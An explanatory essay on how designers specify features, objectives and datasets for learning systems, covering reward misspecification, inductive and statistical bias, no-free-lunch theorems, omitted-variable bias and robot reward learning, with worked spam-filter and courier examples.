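# How designers specify features and objectives for learning systems, and how limited data biases the result

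## What designers decide before a system learns

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a rule from examples or from trial and error, whereas older software followed a rule written by a programmer. Before any learning happens, people still have to choose what the program can measure, which examples it gets and what counts as a good result. Together these choices make up the specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in this broad sense. For a program that learns by trial and error, the specification includes the environment in which the program acts, the rule that scores it and the training algorithm.

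The designers of a spam filter first turn each email into a list of measurements, such as whether the sender is in the recipient's address book, how many links the message has and how often the word "prize" occurs. Each measurement is a feature, and the filter cannot distinguish two messages with the same features. The designers then collect examples, perhaps several thousand messages from volunteers' inboxes. They also need a target variable, the outcome the filter should predict. Nobody can directly observe whether a message was unwanted, so they might use a proxy, or measurable stand-in, such as whether the recipient pressed the "report spam" button. They then choose an objective, the number that training should reduce. It could be the share of messages sorted wrongly, or a weighted count in which one lost letter from a friend counts as much as twenty advertisements let through. Last,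 they pick a class of models, the family of rules from which training selects one, such as weighted sums of the features or neural networks of a certain size.

The filter is an example of supervised learning, in which the program receives inputs paired with labels and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels well. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function instead of labels. An agent, such as a program that steers a robot, takes actions, and the reward function gives a number to each state or action. Training shifts the agent towards behaviour that accumulates more reward. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms for an objective, except that designers generally want to minimise a loss and maximise a reward.

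### Ideal and design specification

What designers build can differ from what they want. In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini called what the designer intended the ideal specification and what the designer implements the design specification. Kenton and colleagues use the same terms. Rudner and Toner illustrate the difference with a robot that moves a mug. Ideally, it moves the mug to the right place in a reasonable time and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. As they describe it, the formula doesn't penalise cracking the mug. Rudner and Toner add a third term, the revealed specification, for what the system does once deployed, which is often when designers discover the omission.

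A design specification can leave too much undecided. Suppose every spam message in the collection has a link and comes from an unknown sender. A filter that relies on links and a filter that relies on senders will score equally well, but they will treat a friend's message with a link differently. This problem is called underspecification, and it occurs in large trained models as well as in simple examples.

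Misspecification occurs when designers get part of the specification wrong, such as the labels or the reward. If many people press "report spam" to get rid of newsletters they signed up for, a filter that blocks newsletters will score well on those labels without doing what its designers wanted. Kenton and colleagues list several ways a reward function can be misspecified. It may contain a bug, miss a detail no one thought of, or use a proxy because the real aim is hard to measure.

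Designers can also specify too much. Suppose they want to prevent collisions, so they require the mug robot to follow one fixed line across the kitchen, even though any safe route would do. If a chair stands on the line, the robot fails because of a requirement that nobody cared about. This overspecification is a kind of misspecification, since the design penalises behaviour that the designers would accept, but the repair is different because they have to remove a requirement.

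### Three meanings of "bias"

The people who make these decisions often hear that their system is biased, and the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey. A preference for straight lines is an inductive bias, and so is a list of features that leaves out the time of day.

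Statistical bias is the systematic error of an estimate. If $\theta$ is the true quantity and $\hat\theta$ is the estimate from a random sample, the bias is $E[\hat\theta]-\theta$, the average estimate over many samples minus the true quantity. If designers estimate the share of spam in all email using only messages that got past the provider's crude first filter, their estimate will be too low on average, no matter how many of those messages they count.

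In everyday speech, and in most public argument, bias means the unfair treatment of a group. Rudner and Toner describe a tool at Amazon that rated job applicants from one to five stars after training on the résumés of people whom the company had hired before. It gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". As a forecast of whom Amazon would have hired in the past, the ratings may have been fairly accurate. The unfairness came in with the choice of what to forecast. (How far Amazon used the tool in practice is unclear.)

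Inductive bias, statistical bias and unfair treatment can each occur without the other two. A student who fits a straight line to measurements of a stretched spring relies on a strong inductive bias, because infinitely many curves fit the points just as closely. If the spring stretches in proportion to the weight and her measuring errors average out to zero, her estimate of the stretch per gram has no statistical bias, and it treats nobody unfairly. A kitchen scale that reads five grams heavy gives statistically biased weights without generalising from anything. A bank that knew every applicant's exact chance of repaying, but required a higher chance from women than from men, would treat women unfairly without learning or misestimating anything.

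### Why a learner needs an inductive bias

Designers should try to avoid unfair treatment, and they can often reduce statistical bias. But Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs inductive bias to generalize beyond its examples.

Choosing too narrow a class of rules can cause trouble. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) point out that if designers fix a language for describing concepts and it does not suit the task, the right concept may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn. An apparent remedy is to admit every possible rule and let the data decide.

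*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through this case with an example about bowls of oatmeal that applies equally to email. Suppose a message has three yes/no features: whether it contains a link, whether its sender is unknown, and whether it mentions money. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message. A rule labels each kind as spam or wanted, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the training data cover six of the eight kinds, and all six are wanted mail. The other two kinds both have a link and an unknown sender, and differ only in whether they mention money. Four of the 256 rules fit the data perfectly.

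| Rule | Link, unknown sender, no money | Link, unknown sender, money |
|---|---|---|
| Never spam | wanted | wanted |
| Spam if all three features are present | wanted | spam |
| Spam if link and unknown sender, but no money | spam | wanted |
| Spam if link and unknown sender | spam | spam |

A learner that settles on "never spam" makes no mistakes on the two unseen kinds if the top rule is true, gets one of them wrong if either middle rule is true, and gets both wrong if the bottom rule is true. The counts are the same if the learner settles on any other rule. Its error averaged over the four rules is therefore always one half, the same as flipping a coin. Even a million more messages of the six familiar kinds would not change that average.

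*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count for $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ inputs already observed. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the observations, and for any unseen input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those rules assign it any given label. With $n=8$, $k=2$ and $m=6$, four rules fit, and for each unseen input, two assign one label and two assign the other. A learner that admits every rule and weights them all equally therefore learns nothing about the label of the next unseen input.

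David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute turned this observation into the no-free-lunch theorem. In the yes/no setting, the theorem is that if all target rules are equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on cases outside its training set. His 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* also includes a version for pairs of algorithms. For any two, there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which the first does better as there are on which the second does.

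Wolpert's favourite illustration compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation is the standard practice of holding back part of the labelled data, training several candidate algorithms on the rest, and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. By the theorem, over all possible targets, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation.

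### The assumption that all rules are equally likely

The theorem is mathematically sound, but its relevance to real spam filters depends on the assumption that every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely. Critics challenged that assumption immediately. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the main objection, made by Rao and colleagues in 1995, that learning is by definition impossible in a world where the assumption holds. It is therefore unsurprising that all algorithms do equally badly in such a world.

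There is also evidence that real labels are not drawn uniformly from all possible labellings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Almost all strings are close to incompressible, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Labels from a uniform draw would therefore nearly always be close to incompressible too. The paper reports that trained networks compressed the labels of two standard image collections well enough to reject a uniform draw with extremely high confidence. The researchers also took tables of data on matters such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as if they were pictures, and fed them to networks designed for images. These networks still had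 a bias toward the correct labels over random ones.

They conclude from this that a single flexible learner with a preference for simple rules can handle a wide range of problems. I think the evidence counts against the common reading of the theorem, that each new problem needs its own algorithm.

The evidence counts against the common reading of the theorem, that each new problem needs its own tailor-made algorithm. Designers still rely on inductive bias, because a preference for simple rules is one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this preference a special and substantive assumption about which models are good, and adds that the choice of language for measuring simplicity is part of the bias.

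Ebtekar and colleagues show with an example how little the data contribute to this preference. Take the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and suppose that an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0, from the rule $f(x)=x$. But $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits just as well and sends 0 to 9. The size of the family a rule comes from does not settle the choice. The second rule is one of the cubic polynomials, a large family that could fit almost any three points, but it also belongs to the family of functions that begin $x^3-4x^2$ and leave only the last two coefficients free. That family has 361 members, the same number as the straight lines. Restricting a system to a small family protects against fitting noise, but the designer still has to judge which small family contains the true function.

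Wolpert's own defence is similar. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he denies that he ever advocated the uniform distribution as a description of the world; he uses it as a tool for comparing algorithms. How well a learner does depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it will meet, and knowing only that this distribution is not uniform is not enough to identify which learner suits it. This seems right, but Wolpert also puts the burden of proof on whoever uses a particular algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that he has never justified the uniform distribution either, or the idea that the universe draws learning problems from some distribution.

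They keep a weaker claim, which needs no such distribution, that any algorithm working from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. They argue that most standard methods also take a second input, a class of models that somebody picked for the task. Learning theory can show that a method does well relative to that class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point, that learning guarantees hold only relative to the restricted class the designers started with. If no rule in the class sorts email well, the resulting filter will be useless even though the guarantee holds.

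In practice, designers reasonably choose assumptions that worked on past problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies to this choice too. If we treat each past problem as a single example and the next problem as the unseen case, every possible next problem is consistent with the record. The researchers propose favouring rules that a short program can compute given all the information already available. They concede that nobody can compute the resulting predictions exactly, so the proposal is an ideal to measure methods against, and a spam filter's designers could not use it directly.

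The designers of an email filter know something about how people write to their friends and how advertisers write to strangers, which gives them reasons to expect some rules and discount others. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which discusses physics, describes the decision as which bias to choose and how explicitly to encode it. For the filter, that means asking which assumptions in its features, examples, labels and objective the designers can justify before it sorts any new messages.

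## Features: what the system is able to take into account

A robot or a loan model, like a spam filter, can use only what its designers choose to measure. If a kitchen robot has no measurement of whether a cup is full, training cannot make it carry full cups more carefully than empty ones, unless something it does measure tends to go with fullness. For example, if full cups usually stand on the right of the counter, the robot can learn to be careful with cups on the right. Much of the trouble with features comes from such stand-ins.

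### Feature maps and linear rewards

A feature map, written $\varphi$, turns each situation $s$ into a list of numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with highway driving. One number might be 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane. The simplest reward function multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

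$$R(s)=w\cdot\varphi(s)=w_1\varphi_1(s)+w_2\varphi_2(s)+\dots+w_k\varphi_k(s)$$

The weights set the trade-offs between features. If a collision has a weight of −100 and driving in the middle lane has a weight of +1, a car that crashes in the middle lane scores −99.

Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the right weights for "driving well". Their program infers a reward from an expert's driving, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. The designers still have to supply the features, $\varphi$. Robotics researchers continue to use rewards that are linear in the features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does so and assumes that the robot starts with a set of candidate features, which may be hand-crafted, learned or taken from a language model.

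Abbeel and Ng's method rests on a short piece of algebra. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule for choosing actions, and let $\gamma$ be a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights come outside the expectation:

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\varphi(s_t)\Big]$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ gives how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average. If the program finds a policy whose totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, that policy's expected reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The program therefore does not need to find the true weights.

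The same equation also limits what the program can learn. Suppose the expert slows down near schools and makes up the time elsewhere, but no feature records whether a school is nearby. Another driver keeps a steady speed throughout and has the same totals for speed, lanes and collisions. Every choice of $w$ gives the two drivers the same score. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the calculation uses only their totals. A more complex formula doesn't help either, because if $\varphi(s)=\varphi(s')$, any function of the features, including a neural network, gives $s$ and $s'$ the same reward.

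Abbeel and Ng offer a guarantee for an incomplete list of features. If the true reward is $w^*\cdot\varphi(s)+r(s)$, where $r(s)$ is the part that the features miss, the program's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest size of $r(s)$ at any state. They call this graceful degradation. That description fits if the features omit a slight dislike of hard braking, but the guarantee is close to worthless if they omit a child in the road, because $r(s)$ is then enormous in some states.

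Designers could try to list every feature anyone can think of, but a long list has a price. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the following number of demonstrations is enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert, except with probability $\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With $\delta=0.05$, going from 5 features to 50 raises the number of demonstrations the formula gives about fourteenfold. Real tasks may need far fewer, but the formula explains why designers keep the feature list short when a system has to learn from a handful of examples.

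### Omitted-variable bias

When a relevant feature is off the list, its effect often turns up under another feature's name. Suppose a courier firm wants to predict journey times. Each journey takes 2 minutes per kilometre and 3 minutes per busy junction, so a journey of $a$ kilometres with $b$ junctions takes $y=2a+3b$ minutes. The firm records kilometres and does not count junctions. In the city where it collects its data, the number of junctions rises on average by 0.8 for each extra kilometre, so $b=0.8a+e$, where $e$ is scatter that averages zero at every distance. Substituting gives

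$$y=2a+3(0.8a+e)=4.4a+3e$$

Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the weight with the smallest total squared error. Here that weight is near 4.4, although a kilometre adds only 2 minutes. The other $3\times0.8=2.4$ minutes come from the junctions.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It occurs when the omitted quantity affects the outcome and is correlated with a feature on the list. If junctions added no time, or if their number were unrelated to distance, the fitted weight would be 2 (in a model with a constant term to absorb the average delay). The bias can also reverse a sign. If longer journeys use the ring road and meet 0.8 fewer junctions for each extra kilometre, the fitted weight is $2-2.4=-0.4$, and the model predicts that longer journeys take less time.

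Inside the city, the weight of 4.4 is the best one for predicting journey time from distance alone, since a ten-kilometre journey takes 44 minutes on average. Then the firm opens a depot in the countryside, where there are no busy junctions. A ten-kilometre journey there takes 20 minutes, but the model still predicts 44.

More city journeys would not have prevented this. The fitted weight differs from 2 partly because of the scatter $e$, and that part shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of journeys. The remaining 2.4 does not depend on the number of journeys, so a million more would only make the firm surer of 4.4. Testing on held-back city journeys would not reveal the error either, because 4.4 predicts those best too. The firm needs a count of junctions, or journeys on which distance and junctions vary independently, but it will look for either only if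 somebody suspects that junctions matter.

Rewards that a system learns from people can also go wrong when a feature is missing. Suppose a woman always steers her robot's coffee cup away from her laptop, which is always by the window. The robot has a feature for distance from the window but none for distance from the laptop, so the learned reward puts a heavy weight on staying away from the window. When she moves the laptop to the kitchen table, the robot carries coffee over it and still stays away from the window.

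### Missing, irrelevant and badly measured features

The courier firm's list of features leaves out the number of junctions. It could also include something irrelevant, such as the colour of the van. With plenty of journeys, the fitted weight on colour tends to zero, so the main drawback of including it is that the system needs more data. With few journeys, colour can pick up some weight by coincidence. It can also pick up weight because another feature is missing. If the red vans all work in the city centre, colour partly substitutes for the junction count, but only while the firm keeps its vans where they are.

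Bad measurement causes a different problem. Suppose junctions add no time, so that $y=2a$, but the odometers are unreliable and add a random error to each distance. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the true distances, the fitted weight shrinks by a factor of $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$, from 2 to 1.6. Adding more journeys to the data doesn't correct this. A weight of 1.6 is right for predictions from those odometers, but if the firm installs accurate ones and keeps the old weight, the model will underestimate how long the long journeys take. Some measurement errors, such as recording every distance in miles instead of kilometres, are harmless because the fitted weight changes to match.

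A feature can also be measured exactly but have the wrong scope. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, gives the example of a robot that tracks distance from laptops when its user cares about all electronic devices. The paper distinguishes this fault from missing a feature or tracking an irrelevant one, and the researchers tested each fault separately on a small simulated grid. They scored the resulting routes from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). A method that can only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing and 0.95 when the list contained an irrelevant one, but 0.59 when a feature was too narrow.

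It is a toy test, and the figures depend on what the researchers put on the grid. But they fit the algebra in one respect, which is that an irrelevant feature can do fairly little harm. They also suggest that designers who respond to every failure by adding features will sometimes leave the real fault unfixed.

### Detecting and teaching a missing feature

A robot's user may notice that the designers left out a feature. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what happens when a person pushes a robot arm off its planned path. The usual methods treat the push as evidence about the weights of the robot's known features. They compare the planned path with the path that the push implies, and adjust the weights so that the pushed path scores better. If the person was moving a cup away from a laptop and the robot has no laptop feature, these methods adjust the weights of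 whatever known features the push happened to change.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that keeping a probability for every possible set of weights isn't enough, because the probabilities only rank the sets against one another, and all of them may be wrong.

The remedy proposed by Bobu and colleagues starts from a standard model of human behaviour, in which a person chooses a path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$. At $\beta=0$ the person acts at random, and at large $\beta$ the person nearly always picks the best path. Most methods fix $\beta$ beforehand, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the feature weights. If a person's behaviour looks close to random under every possible set of weights, either the person is very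 clumsy or the features leave out something the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues take a low $\beta$ as a sign of missing features.

When a person pushes the robot, the program computes the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate of $\beta$ is inversely proportional to the difference in squared effort between the real push and the gentlest one. If the person pushes with an effort of 5 and the gentlest push has an effort of 4.9, the difference is $25-24.01=0.99$, and the known features account for the push well. If the gentlest push has an effort of 1, the difference is 24 and the robot's confidence is about 24 times lower, since most of the person's effort apparently went into something the known features don't measure.

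Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this check can fail when the known features explain an input fairly well even though the person wanted something else. The program then wrongly treats the missing feature as noise. This could happen with the robot by the window, since a push away from the laptop is also an efficient push away from the window. The researchers expect such errors to become more common as the set of possible rewards gets richer, and the only remedy they see is much more human input of different kinds.

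After detecting that a feature is missing, the robot still has to learn it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) let a person teach the feature. When confidence falls below a chosen threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. To give one, the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, with the feature's value decreasing throughout the movement. In the laptop example, she starts with the cup directly above the laptop and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this several times, from different heights and in different directions.

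She never has to put a number on anything. Each trace supplies comparisons, because every earlier position should have a higher feature value than every later one. By simple counting, a trace of 40 positions gives 780 ordered pairs. A small neural network $\varphi_\psi$ learns the feature from these pairs. Its training treats the probability that position $s$ has a higher value than position $s'$ as

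$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\varphi_\psi(s)}}{e^{\varphi_\psi(s)}+e^{\varphi_\psi(s')}}$$

and adjusts the network so that the pairs in the traces become probable. This leaves room for the occasional slip of the hand. An extra term pulls all the starting positions towards one shared high value and all the end positions towards a shared low one. The program then adds the new feature to the list with a weight of zero, returns to the push that it could not explain, updates the weight, and plans a new path.

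The researchers tried this on a robot arm with seven joints. An expert taught it six features, including height above the table, distance from a laptop and distance from a person, with three times as much clearance in front of the person as at the side. The researchers then compared the learned feature values with the true ones at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. Most of the learned features were close to the true ones, and the table and laptop features needed only four traces. The hardest feature, which penalises passing over or between two objects, had roughly the right shape but missed the detail.

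Bobu and colleagues then tested whether a taught feature leads to a better reward. In each of three tasks, the robot already had one relevant and one irrelevant feature but lacked another relevant one. The comparison method trained a neural network on demonstrations of the whole task, using the raw positions of the joints and objects as well as the known features. It received more data points, but they found that the reward from taught features was closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried.

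The user study is weaker evidence. It had twelve participants, eleven of them men, all aged 18 to 30 and with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a cursor. Each gave ten traces for each of three features, and the results were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant ($p=.0964$), but a test with only twelve people could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also told participants which features to teach, whereas a person in a real kitchen would have to work out what was missing.

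In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) made the task harder by starting the robot with no features. The person taught all of them before demonstrating how to combine them. With an expert teacher, the method did better than the rival when the true reward had two or three features, and about as well when it had one. With features taught by the novices, it had no reliable advantage, though in this comparison the rival had expert demonstrations on the physical arm, while the novices used a cursor. Even so, errors in several badly taught features seem to add up.

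Somebody also chose what to include in the raw input. Here it had 27 numbers for the positions of joints and objects, plus the orientation of the robot's hand. No set of traces could teach this network whether a cup is full, because a full cup and an empty one in the same place produce identical numbers. The researchers had trouble with misleading correlations when they trained on positions and orientations together, and they report results only for training on one or the other. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract for people to know how to teach it.

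### Hand-designed or learned features

The rival method in those experiments belongs to a tradition whose proponents prefer not to have people specify features at all. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge.

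Sutton takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and other hand-defined features, but later discarded them for neural networks that learn their own features. Sutton argues that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation", and that building in knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds progress back.

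This is a strong argument against writing edge detectors by hand, but a weaker argument that designers can stop making assumptions. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and designers chose to build those in. Convolution applies the same small filter at every place in an image, and an invariance makes the output ignore some change, such as a shift to the left. Ignoring position suits a program that names the object in a photograph, but a program that has to say which shelf the object is on needs that information.

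Every choice of a class of models carries an assumption of this kind, and Bobu and colleagues count neural networks among those classes.

Learned features depend on the training data and objective too. Suppose a network learns to name kitchen objects from photographs. Training does not reward it for representing whether a cup is full, because "cup" is the right answer either way. A robot that later uses this network for its features may have no feature for fullness, even though the camera recorded it. And if every photograph of a wine glass showed a full one, the network could confuse the glass with the wine.

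Sutton could accept most of this. He wants designers to build in methods for discovering structure, and an architecture and a training objective are arguably parts of such a method. The remaining disagreement is about where his historical pattern applies. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, grants that scale keeps winning and asks on what range of problems. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, and speech recognition can be checked against transcripts. A household robot has to learn what counts as success, and its evidence comes from one person pushing its arm. Bobu, Wiggert and their co-workers concede that the rival method might catch up with theirs given enough demonstrations, but faster chips don't help a person give demonstrations any faster.

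### Features from language and vision models

Models trained on huge amounts of text and images offer a way around that shortage, because they may already contain much of what a user would otherwise have to teach. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the user only has to make a complaint, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then judges whether the robot's current features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to compute it. It then guesses the user's broader intention and widens the feature, here from laptops to electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant.

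The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They report higher rewards than methods limited to one kind of edit, both in simulation and in a study with real people's corrections and demonstrations on a real robot. The widening step calls for some caution, because the complaint doesn't establish whether this user minds about a pocket calculator, and the model relies instead on what people in general would probably want. A user with unusual preferences would be a harder case than the grid tests, where the hazards were things nearly everybody avoids, such as hot stoves and lava.

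Some researchers remove people from the design of the reward. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to write part of the reward function and to supply the rest by judging videos of the robot's behaviour. They aim for alignment with human intent and describe their method as working without human involvement. Any knowledge of what people want then has to come from the models' earlier training or from the task description. If the models overlook something when they write the reward, they may well overlook it again when they judge the videos.

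Proposing a feature is also easier than measuring it. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) had three language models rate the same online arguments for qualities such as how positive they were and how interesting they would be if true. Two of the models agreed moderately on positivity, with a correlation of 0.64. Agreement was weaker for all pairs on "interesting if true", one of the features that best predicted persuasion. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models estimated how common a property is within a category, and the correlation with people's estimates ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 depending on the model. Averaging over a group of models gave correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. A designer who relies on one model could therefore get bad measurements, like those from the courier firm's odometers, so averaging several models seems a sensible precaution.

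The most direct evidence on whether measured features match what people care about concerns chatbots. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The researchers computed one feature from the text of each answer to match each quality, and five others that the survey had not mentioned.

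Among answers to the same prompt, unmentioned features such as length, formatting and the language of refusal were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the seven designed to match the survey. So a designer who had taken the survey as a complete list of features would have missed a good part of what the ratings rewarded. (Whether people really care about length is another matter, since a long answer may simply look thorough.)

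People who said they valued a quality did still tend to prefer answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not prefer answers that scored higher on the matching text feature. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the measurements. People may know that they want factual answers, but a formula for factual-sounding text may fail to identify them.

Participants' specific complaints predicted how much weight they gave length in their ratings, but their general priorities did not. Those who asked in their written comments for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. If Chen and colleagues are right, designers who want to know whether length belongs in $\varphi$ will learn more from a user's complaint about one long answer than from a questionnaire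 about her values.

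## Datasets: what a fixed and limited sample assumes

Once designers have chosen features, they still need examples, and every dataset has a limited size and a particular source. As with the courier firm's fitted weight, more examples from the same source reduce random error but not bias. Suppose the designers of the spam filter want to estimate what share of all email is spam. The true share is 45%, but they collect messages from volunteers at a university, where the share is 30%. Their estimate will typically miss the university's 30% by about 4.6 percentage points with 100 messages and by about 0.46 points with 10,000, but the 15-point gap between the university's share and the share for all email will be the same in both cases.

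A random sample of 100 messages from all email would typically give an answer about 5 points away from 45%, which is much closer than a million messages from the volunteers would get. But the designers can't easily get such a sample, because nobody has a list of all email to draw from.

### Bias, variance and noise

A standard formula splits the error of a trained model along similar lines. Let $x$ be the features of a case, and let the outcome be $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true rule and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. The designers collect a dataset, and training produces a model $\hat f$. If they could repeat the whole collection many times, in the same way and at the same size, they would get a slightly different model each time. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average of those models' predictions. The expected squared error on a new case is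 then

$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{(\bar f(x)-f(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

It follows from writing the error $y-\hat f$ as the sum of $f-\bar f$, $\bar f-\hat f$ and $\varepsilon$, and squaring the sum. The cross terms average to zero because $\bar f$ is by definition the average of $\hat f$, and the noise in a new case is independent of the training data.

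More examples usually reduce the variance but not the noise. They also don't correct a fault in how the designers collect data, because every imagined repetition has the same fault. If $f$ is the true rule for everybody's email and all the examples come from one university, any difference between $f$ and the rule for that university's email becomes part of the bias. So does the error from a false assumption in the class of models.

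Even so, designers with little data are often right to make an assumption they know to be false. The courier firm, for example, now wants to predict the average delay in each of 20 districts. Delays on single journeys have a variance of 100 around their district's average (about 10 minutes either way), and the 20 true averages have a variance of 4 (about 2 minutes either way). The firm can average each district's journeys separately, or it can pretend all the districts are alike and use one shared average. With $m$ journeys from each district, the separate averages have no bias and a variance of $100/m$. The shared average has a mean squared bias of 4 and a variance of $100/(20m)=5/m$.

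With five journeys per district, the separate averages have an error of 20 and the shared average has an error of 5, leaving out the noise, which is the same for both. With a hundred journeys per district, the errors are 1 and 4.05. Below about 24 journeys per district, the firm does better with the shared average, even though its assumption is false. This is why small datasets push designers towards strong assumptions. A strong assumption usually means a model with few adjustable numbers, but a model with few adjustable numbers can still be very flexible. The curve $a\sin(bx)$ has only two, and at a high enough frequency it can pass close to almost any set of points.

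The bias of 4 is an average over districts, so it would also be 4 if 19 districts were identical and the twentieth had delays about nine minutes longer. The shared average would still be a good choice overall, but it would be almost nine minutes too low for that one district.

### Rare groups in a test

Tests can hide the same problem. Imagine that the spam filter makes no errors on 1,000 test messages, of which 10 are in Welsh. If its true error rate on some kind of message is $p$, and the messages are independent, it gets $n$ of them all right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

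$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is about 26% for the 10 Welsh messages and about 0.3% for the other 990. A filter that misjudges one Welsh message in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time.

To bring the Welsh limit down to 1%, the designers need 299 Welsh messages without a single error. If one message in a hundred is in Welsh, they would have to collect roughly 30,000 messages to get that many, so looking specifically for Welsh messages takes much less work.

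The formula also gives too low an upper limit if the messages resemble one another. Ten issues of the same school newsletter are closer to one test case than to ten. The designers can only do this calculation for groups that somebody recorded. If nobody recorded each message's language, they have only a perfect score on 1,000 messages and an upper limit of 0.3% on the overall error rate.

### The choices behind a dataset

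Looking for Welsh messages is one of many decisions about what goes into a dataset. The spam filter's designers might make the following choices, each of which assumes something about the mail the filter will later sort.

| Choice | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Volunteers at one university | Other people get similar mail |
| Period | Messages from one spring | Spammers won't change their methods, and the season doesn't matter |
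| Filters | A program drops messages under five words | Very short messages are rare in use, or resemble longer ones |
| Categories | "Spam" and "wanted" | Every message belongs to one of the two |
| Annotators | Three students settle the doubtful cases | Recipients would agree with the students |
| Exclusions | No messages with attachments, for privacy | An attachment makes no difference to whether a message is spam |

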